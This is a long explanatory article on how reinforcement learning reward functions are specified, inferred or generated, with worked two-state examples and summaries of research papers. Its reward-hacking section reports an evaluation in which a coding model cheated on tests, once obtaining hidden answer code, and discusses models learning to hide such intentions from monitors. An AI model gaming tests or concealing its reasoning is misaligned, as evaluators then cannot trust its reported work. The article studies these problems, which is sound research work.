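# Where reward functions come from: hand design, inverse reinforcement learning and automatic generation

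## Reward functions, and why learning many tasks needs many of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trial and error. The agent isn't shown the right action. It receives a number, called the reward, after each step and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, and it alone defines success. The same robot in the same room could learn to clean the floor under one reward function and to hold the door open under another. The standard theory assumes that the reward function is given, but a person or a program has to supply it. An agent that has to learn a thousand tasks would seem to need a thousand reward functions.

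### A world with two states

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the dynamics. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

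A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

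The value of a state is the expected return when the policy chooses every action, including the first. If an action in some state has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes there, switching to it gives a policy that is at least as good in every state. If no such switch exists, the policy is optimal.

Suppose a world has two states, L and R, and two actions. From either state, action 1 always leads to R and action 2 always leads to L. The discount is 0.9, and at each step, including the first, the agent receives the reward of its current state. The task "be in R" gives a reward of 1 in R and 0 in L. An agent that starts in R and always chooses action 1 collects a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from L, the same policy misses the first reward and collects 9. An agent that starts in L and chooses action 2 once before switching permanently to action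 1 collects 8.1.

### One policy, many tasks

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as one particular reward function on a given MDP, and that is the sense of the word here: two tasks in the same world share their dynamics and differ only in what pays. In multi-task reinforcement learning each task has a label $z$, and the policy sees the label along with the state. The objective is the average, over tasks, of the expected return:

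$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, z)}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_z(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $p(z)$ is the frequency with which each task comes up and $r_z$ is its reward function. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, write down the same kind of average, with an added bonus for randomness in the policy, and they take the distribution of tasks as known before anything else happens.

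This formula takes $r_z$ as given. To compute $J$ for even one policy, a computer has to evaluate $r_z(s,a)$ at the states the agent visits, and to improve the policy it has to do so repeatedly. The reward functions are therefore an input to training, just as the simulator or the robot is.

The two-state world shows what goes wrong without them. Suppose we add a second task, "be in L", which gives a reward of 1 in L and 0 in R. The two tasks come up equally often, and the agent starts in L. An agent that sees the label goes to R for the first task, for a return of 9, and stays in L for the second, for a return of 10, so it averages 9.5. An agent that sees neither the label nor the rewards has to behave the same way under both tasks, so its average return is its return under the averaged reward. That reward is 0.5 in both states, so every policy gets a return of $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ and the agent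 has nothing to learn.

In an intermediate case, the agent gets no label but sees each reward after it moves. Its first move is a guess. The reward it collected in L then identifies the task, since one task gives a reward of 1 there and the other gives 0, and the agent acts correctly from the second move on. Its average is 9.05 whichever way it guessed; having to identify the task lowers the average by 0.45. This is a small example of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it needs very little experience to learn a new one.

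One might hope that meta-reinforcement learning lightens the designer's load, since the machine now learns part of the learning procedure too. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the load only moves. The meta-learner takes the family of rewards $r_z$ and the distribution $p(z)$ as inputs, and it copes best with new tasks that resemble the ones it trained on, so somebody has to choose the training tasks well. In their phrase, the method "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design". (They go on to let the machine propose the tasks itself.)

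The work of specifying reward functions depends a lot on the tasks. For tasks of the form "reach state $g$", a single formula, with a reward of 1 in $g$ and 0 elsewhere, covers as many tasks as there are states. The task label $z$ can even be made part of the state, which gives a single reward function over pairs $(s,z)$, and the difference between one reward function and many can then seem like a matter of notation. But this works only because the goal tasks share a common form. "Tidy the kitchen" and "don't frighten the cat" share none, so for tasks like these each $r_z$ has to be specified separately.

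### Copying, with no reward at all

An agent that maximises $J$ needs the rewards first, but an agent can also learn many tasks without a reward function, by copying a demonstrator. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrator's recorded states and actions as examples for supervised learning, which fits a model to known answers. It looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid s, z)$ over the recordings. In the two-state world, four recorded moves are enough: action 1 from each state with the label "be in R", and action 2 from each state with the label "be in L". The clone averages 9.5, the same as the agent that had the rewards.

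A clone can fail if one of those recordings is missing. If the demonstrator of "be in R" started in R and stayed there, the recordings don't show what to do in L, and a clone in L has no basis for choosing an action. If it happens to pick action 2, it stays in L forever and earns 0 of a possible 9, with no signal that anything is wrong. Real systems have a milder form of this problem, since a careful driver gives few examples of how to get back onto the road. Cloning also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones, and nothing in the training pushes the clone to do better than the person it copies.

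Cloning still works at scale where recordings are plentiful. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that current general-purpose models for robot arms, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, learn from human demonstrations in this way, but that nobody has recordings of motor commands on a comparable scale for the whole body of a walking robot. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes a second limit: models that clone large sets of demonstrations do well when the data are good and aimed at the task, but they tend to reproduce what the data contain and struggle with tasks that are not there. Cloning therefore removes the need for many rewards, but learning many tasks then requires many demonstrations.

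### Learning the world first and the reward last

A second way round keeps the reward but asks for it much later. It goes back to a simple piece of algebra in Barreto and colleagues' paper (with older roots, which they acknowledge). Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot w$, where $\phi$ is a list of measured quantities and $w$ a list of weights. Put this into the definition of the Q-value. The weights don't change from step to step, so they come out of the sum:

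$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the policy's successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent will accumulate if it starts with action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. It depends on the dynamics, the features and the policy, but not on the task, which enters only through the weights $w$. Once an agent knows $\psi^\pi$, it can evaluate that policy on a new task by taking the dot product of $\psi^\pi$ and the new task's weights.

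If the features in the two-state world are "is in L" and "is in R", the successor features of the policy that always chooses action 1 are the discounted time it will spend in each state.

| State and first action | Time in L | Time in R | Q-value for "be in R", $w=(0,1)$ | Q-value for "be in L", $w=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, action 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| L, action 2 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
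| R, action 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| R, action 2 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

The agent in this table has only learned to go to R. When it is given the weights for "be in L", the last column shows a higher value for action 2 in both states. Choosing action 2 is the optimal policy for this task, which the agent has never practised. One round of improvement is enough in this very small world, but it won't always reach the optimum. Barreto and colleagues extend the idea to a library of policies. For each action, the agent takes the highest Q-value that any policy in the library has on the new task, then picks the action with the highest of these values. Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact Q-values the result does at least as well as every policy in the library. They also bound the shortfall from the optimum by a multiple of the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones.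 At a discount of 0.9, the multiple is 20 times the size of the largest feature vector, so the bound for the example above is about 28, although the return can't exceed 10. The bound formalises an intuition about similar tasks more than it predicts performance.

Their experiments are better evidence. In a simulated set of four rooms, where the value of the objects changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the return of an earlier method that also reuses old policies. In a second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and improved on the other 8 as well. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, which are in effect the 12 reward functions, so the designers had already specified rewards for the 8 tasks the agent did not practise. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning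 Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extends the guarantees to tasks that no weighting of the features can express, and shows that actual rewards can serve as the features. Successor features help an agent perform more tasks with the reward functions it has, but it still needs some to begin with.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) dropped both the ready-made features and the practice tasks. Let $M^\pi$ be the matrix of expected discounted visits from every starting state-action pair to every pair. Multiplying it by any reward vector $r$ gives the action values, $Q^\pi = M^\pi r$. The method learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and a "forward-backward" factorisation $M^{\pi_z} = F_z^\top B$. Roughly, $F_z$ encodes where each starting point leads and $B$ encodes how to reach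 each point. The policy $\pi_z$ is defined to choose, in every state, the action with the largest entry in $F_z^\top z$.

Given a reward $r$, let $z = Br$. The Q-values of $\pi_z$ under this reward are $M^{\pi_z} r = F_z^\top B r = F_z^\top z$, which $\pi_z$ already maximises. Changing its choice of action therefore can't improve it, so $\pi_z$ is optimal for $r$. In practice, neural networks approximate $F$ and $B$, and the agent computes $z$ by averaging $r(s,a)\,B(s,a)$ over stored experience, with no planning or further training.

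A reward on a large world is a very long list of numbers, and $z$ has only $d$ numbers, so it can't hold all of it. Touati and Ollivier note that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Suppose that in the two-state world $B$ records only the state, and that the stored experience contains all four pairs of state and action equally often. The task "choose action 1" gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and $-1$ for action 2. These rewards cancel in each state, even if both are multiplied by a million, so $z$ is zero and the agent treats the task as if it had no reward.

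Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is four in the two-state world and infinite for a robot with continuous movements. With any smaller $d$, the error in the predicted optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone cares about those rewards. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation.

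Zheng and colleagues also trained the forward-backward method in a world of three states and three actions, small enough to compute the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, its predictions of future visits were still off by about 0.04, a modest error but on a very simple problem. They attribute the error to a circular dependency in which the representation describes the policies but is also used to derive them. Their own variant describes only the policy that collected the data and takes a single step of improvement from there, as in the table above. Its errors were $10^{-7}$ or less, though measured against its own, easier target. On ten simulated control domains, it was best or close to best in five. It scored 645 on a four-legged walker, compared with 246 for the original method, but only 3 on a cube-moving task where the best rival scored 30.

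### Rewards that come back in

The largest tests of reward-free pretraining so far are on humanoid bodies. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that forward-backward training with a limited $d$ and patchy data tends to collapse into a few policies that are poor at the tasks of interest. To address this for a simulated humanoid, they used a large collection of human motion capture. A second network learns to tell the recorded motions from the agent's own, and the agent earns a reward for motions that pass as human, so "reward-free" pretraining here still involves a reward. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, can be given a reward function, a pose or a motion to imitate, and it is competitive with methods that train on each task separately.

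Li and colleagues applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints to control. They kept the motion-capture reward and added penalties, such as one for driving a joint to its limit, which might damage the hardware. The robot tracked motions, reached poses and performed tasks specified by reward functions, all without retraining. In simulation, the reward tasks seemed to suffer more than motion tracking from limited information and randomised physics. An idealised version, with full knowledge of the simulator's state and undisturbed physics, scored 299.3 on the reward tasks, while the deployable version, under randomised physics, scored 221.9, about a quarter less. The deployable version's error in tracking motions was less than 3 per cent higher, though the two scales are hard to compare. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) proposes starting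 with the policy available without retraining and improving it through a few interactions on the task itself, which means evaluating the task's reward more times.

During this "reward-free" training, the robot maximised a sum of three terms. The first is $F_z^\top z$ for randomly drawn $z$. Each $z$ stands for a reward function, so this term gives the robot practice on tasks the algorithm generated. The second term rewards moving like the people in the recordings, and the third applies the penalties that the engineers wrote.

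The claim that many tasks need many reward functions therefore holds strictly for training on the multi-task objective, where every $r_z$ has to exist before training starts. In pretraining methods like forward-backward, the algorithm makes its own rewards for pretraining, but the user still has to specify the task afterwards, as a reward or as something that stands in for one. The claim fails for behavioural cloning, which needs demonstrations of every task instead. Where the claim holds, the rewards have to come from one of the sources of the three terms in the humanoid's training. A person can write them, a program can infer them from what people do, or a machine can generate them.

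## Rewards written by hand, and how they fail

The most direct way to get a reward function is for someone to write it. The simplest kind gives 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step. This sparse reward is easy to state correctly but hard to learn from. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and until then every attempt earns 0. A dense reward gives a signal at most steps, such as a few points for every metre closer to the goal. Designers add such signals to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping.

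### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had an agent learn simultaneously to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

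The same failure occurs in the two-state world. When the task is "be in R", an agent that starts in R and stays there collects 10. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1.8 for each move from L to R. An agent that starts in R and alternates between R and L now collects $(1 + 0.9 \times 1.8)/(1-0.81) \approx 13.8$, more than it would by staying. Under the original reward, alternating is worth only 5.3.

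Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a hint needs to be safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it goes back. To see what this does to a whole run, add up the discounted terms:

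$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and again with a minus sign in the next term, so the two cancel. The potential has to be bounded so that the last term, which has nothing to cancel it, shrinks to zero. The return of every run from $s$ therefore changes by $-\Phi(s)$. Averaging over runs gives $Q^\pi_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every policy $\pi$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their order and the best policy stay the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

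With $\Phi(L)=0$ and $\Phi(R)=2$, the two-state world looks like this:

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to R | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| L to L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R to R | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| R to L | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus for moving to R is still 1.8, but leaving R now subtracts 2 from the reward. Staying in R is worth $0.8/0.1 = 8$ and shuttling is worth about 3.3, each exactly 2 less than under the original reward.

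The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, here 9 for L and 10 for R. With these numbers every correct action gets a new reward of 0 and every wrong one gets $-0.9$, so the agent can tell them apart after a single step. A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial Q-values, so the potential serves as a first guess about how good each state is, which the learner then corrects.

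Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some world. It needn't do so in every world. In the two-state world, a bonus of 0.5 for moving to R is harmless, since shuttling only pays if the bonus exceeds 1, but a designer who doesn't know the dynamics can't rely on that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes on to characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. (The theorem is bad news for anyone who wants to infer a reward from behaviour, because the behaviour can't reveal $\Phi$.)

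### How people actually write rewards

Potential shaping stops hints from changing which policy is best, but it can't fix a wrong reward, and it requires the designer to keep the reward and the hints separate. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found hints in at least 13. Some rewarded the car for keeping to the middle of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The researchers studied ten of the 19 closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten used hints, and none of the eight separated them from the true reward or discussed whether they changed the best policy.

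The simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward.

A stricter test finds the crash rate at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip and $p$ the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point satisfies

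$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway totals $-10$ and a parked car gets 0. Then $p$ is one half, and the reward function puts a car that crashes every 15 kilometres on a par with a parked one. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the total for a crash would have to be about minus one million. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

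Such small penalties have a practical purpose. With a realistic penalty, an agent that still drives badly does best by staying parked, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would leave the true reward alone and handle the problem with temporary shaping, in which the collision penalty starts small and rises to its proper size as the driving improves. The designer would still have to specify the proper size, which the published rewards did not do.

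Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in eight publications. All eight used trial and error: the researchers trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the weights and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

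The researchers trained agents on each of 5,196 such functions with Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience) and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then changed a setting of the algorithm and ranked the functions again. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of those comparisons changed the discount factor, which can alter the best policy as well as the learning. Changing the learning rate gives cleaner evidence, and the agreement there was 0.11. Swapping the algorithm had similar effects on a set of 107 functions. With one of these functions, agents accumulated an average true score of 232,055 using the algorithm DDQN and 107 using A2C. Because these totals cover all of training, a function can score low either because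 agents learn slowly from it or because it sets the wrong goal. A designer who tunes a reward by watching agents learn mixes up the two in the same way.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward for this world. The available algorithms could all learn from the sparse reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants added hints. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study counts this as overfitting, which is a generous definition because one algorithm out of three is enough.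 The study also covers only one toy world.

One participant gave $-1$ for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, $-0.35$ for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number seems sensible as a rating of a single state, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Most participants (83 per cent) rated states one by one in this way, while 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. This is the same mistake as in the bicycle example, though the participants had studied the subject.

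### Tasks that no reward expresses

Even a careful designer cannot always find a correct reward if it has to be a Markov reward, the kind in every formula so far. A Markov reward depends on the present state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer state a task without numbers, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It proves that for each of these three forms there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

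One of their examples fits into the two-state world. The agent may start in either state, and the designer wants it to use a different action in each. Two policies do this. One stays in its starting state (action 2 in L, action 1 in R), and the other alternates between states (action 1 in L, action 2 in R). Any reward that makes both policies optimal must give both actions the highest Q-value in L, since each action is taken there by one of the policies, and the same is true in R. But then every policy is optimal, including always going to R, which the designer wanted to rule out.

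A more natural case is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it keeps going the same way. A reward that depends only on the robot's position can't express this. If the state also recorded the last move, a reward for repeating that move could, so the limit on what a reward can express depends on how the state is described. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which re-examines the counterexamples, stresses the same point. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks of more practical interest, namely those with several objectives, those with a particular attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens.

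Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A policy's return is a sum of the rewards weighted by the policy's expected discounted visits, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard linear program solves all the inequalities together. The procedure needs the full dynamics and a complete statement of the task, which the designers of driving rewards could not supply. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a correct reward in each of several worlds without having a single reward that is correct in all of them. There may therefore be no correct reward for a designer to write without knowing which world the agent will be in.

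### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring high on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. The circling bicycle is an early example, and a well-known later one is a boat in a racing game that loops in place to collect points and never finishes the race. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

Language models that write software now do something similar on a larger scale. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one run, the model obtained hidden code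 that contained the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

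METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Its horizon is more than twenty times longer under the most lenient rule. The tasks and the model's work are the same in every row. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its documentation for the model, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

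These scores come from a test and may not be the rewards the model was trained on. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The figures therefore don't establish that a faulty training reward caused the cheating. They do show how much meeting a written standard of success can differ from doing the intended task when a capable system works on it. The same problem arises in systems that set their own tasks and rely on faulty automatic checkers.

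The obvious repair is to penalise cheating, but in practice the penalty falls on the cheating that someone detects, and hidden cheating escapes it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. It even takes some comfort in how openly this model misbehaved, and says that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication; METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

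### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will keep making mistakes. Its robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the settings the designer had in mind. This approach suits the rewards written by Booth and colleagues' participants, most of which were right for the easy layouts but many of which were wrong for the hard ones.

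Let the true reward be a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $w$, and let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote for a training world $\tilde M$. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ if it maximised the written reward, and records the average total of each feature in a vector $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write $\tilde w$ if the resulting behaviour is good by the true reward, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)$. The number $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible $w$ given what the designer wrote:

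$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w'.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and $\tilde\phi'$ is the feature vector that another possible written reward $\tilde w'$ would have produced.

Suppose one of the features is "is on lava" and the training world has no lava. The lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is then zero whatever the designer writes. The weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, and a written weight of zero is no evidence that lava is harmless.

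Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Maximising the expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average weight on lava depends on the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample several sets of weights from the posterior and judge each step of a route by the set that scores it lowest. These scores need a common reference point, because adding a constant to a feature changes which option looks risky. The average feature totals from the training world worked best in their trials.

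They tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map had 5 per cent lava. Robots that took the written reward literally drove into lava more often than cautious robots, which used the posterior. In a second version, two sensors always gave matching terrain readings on the training map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, and the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified. A harder version removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped, but both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had classes only for dirt, grass and target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target. The cautious robots inferred the reward from behaviour planned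 on terrain that the classifier had already labelled. Because those labels are a non-linear function of the raw measurements, it was harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. Their method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that designers err at random, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants tended to make the same mistake. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written reward with a series of questions in which the designer compares candidate reward functions, and did substantially better than the original method in test worlds.

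The integral in the posterior takes a lot of computation, since each possible written reward requires solving a planning problem. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' two shortcuts avoids the integral by using inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes the behaviour that the written reward would produce in the training world, treats it as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and infers the true reward from them. A designer who can demonstrate the right behaviour directly could skip writing a reward.

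## Inferring a reward from optimal behaviour, 1998–2004

Control engineers worked backwards from behaviour to objectives decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. An engineer who designs an autopilot writes a control law, a rule that turns measurements into steering commands, and judges it by a cost it should keep low. The control law corresponds to a policy, and the cost to a reward with its sign reversed. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law and sought every cost for which that law is the best possible, the reverse of the usual problem.

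Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, explain why the inverse problem was worth studying. Designers at the time chose cost functions by trial and error, much as designers of reward functions do now. Kalman hoped to learn what all optimal control laws have in common, regardless of the cost function.

The simplest case fits on a few lines. Let $x$ be an error that shrinks by itself at rate $a$, and let the controller push on it with $u=-Kx$:

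$$\dot x = -ax + u, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^\infty (q\,x^2 + u^2)\,dt.$$

The number $q$ sets how much error matters compared with effort. Standard theory gives an equation for the best $K$ for each $q$. Solving it for $q$ gives $q = K(K+2a)$, so an observer who knows $K$ can recover the cost function. With $a=1$, a controller with $K=2$ is optimal for $q=8$. A controller with $K=-0.5$ pushes the error the wrong way, though too weakly to stop it shrinking, and is optimal only for $q=-0.75$, which rewards error.

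Kalman's general condition covers linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. To check it, one cuts the feedback loop, sends a signal in at the cut, and subtracts the signal that comes back. A stable control law is optimal exactly when the difference is at least as large as the original signal at every frequency. In the example, this means $q \ge 0$.

Obermayer and Muckler applied the method to people. They took published mathematical models of human operators tracking a moving target and computed the cost each operator seemed to minimise. The more complicated systems had more unknown weights than equations, so they had to set some weights by assumption. Several of the others came out negative, as if the operators wanted errors, and the results showed little consistency. Most of the data came from one person per condition. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that the operators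 might minimise something other than a quadratic cost, or respond to quantities the fitted models left out.

They also warned that every controller, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved a version of this for linear feedback, provided the quadratic cost may include a product of state and control. For example, the cost $(u+Kx)^2$ is never negative, and the control law $u=-Kx$ keeps it at zero for any $K$. The same problem later arose in reinforcement learning.

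### Why look for a reward

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for reinforcement learning in 1998. In his statement of it, quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011), an observer must use measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of its surroundings to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

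One of Russell's reasons was scientific. Nobody can look up the reward function of a person or an animal, so anyone modelling their behaviour has to infer it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and singing birds as early examples. The other reason was practical, since many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they optimise when they ride a bicycle. He is less sure that the approach makes sense in finance, where the reward is money and does not have to be inferred. Choi and Kim give the example of a telephone dialogue system. Its designers can estimate how often the system misrecognises a caller's words by counting errors in recordings, but they cannot use such counts to decide how to balance completing the call successfully against asking the caller fewer questions.

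An observer who wants a machine to imitate someone could have it copy the person's actions. The usual reason for inferring a reward instead comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which calls the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) calls this a presupposition of the whole field, which is fair, because whether the claim holds depends on the case.

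A reward function is not always shorter than a policy. In the two-state world, a policy lists two actions and a reward function lists two numbers, so neither is shorter. One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments uses a grid of 16,384 squares. A policy for that grid needs an action for every square, while the reward needs only 64 numbers, most of them zero. The reward is this short because the designers divided the grid into 64 regions and gave all squares in a region the same reward.

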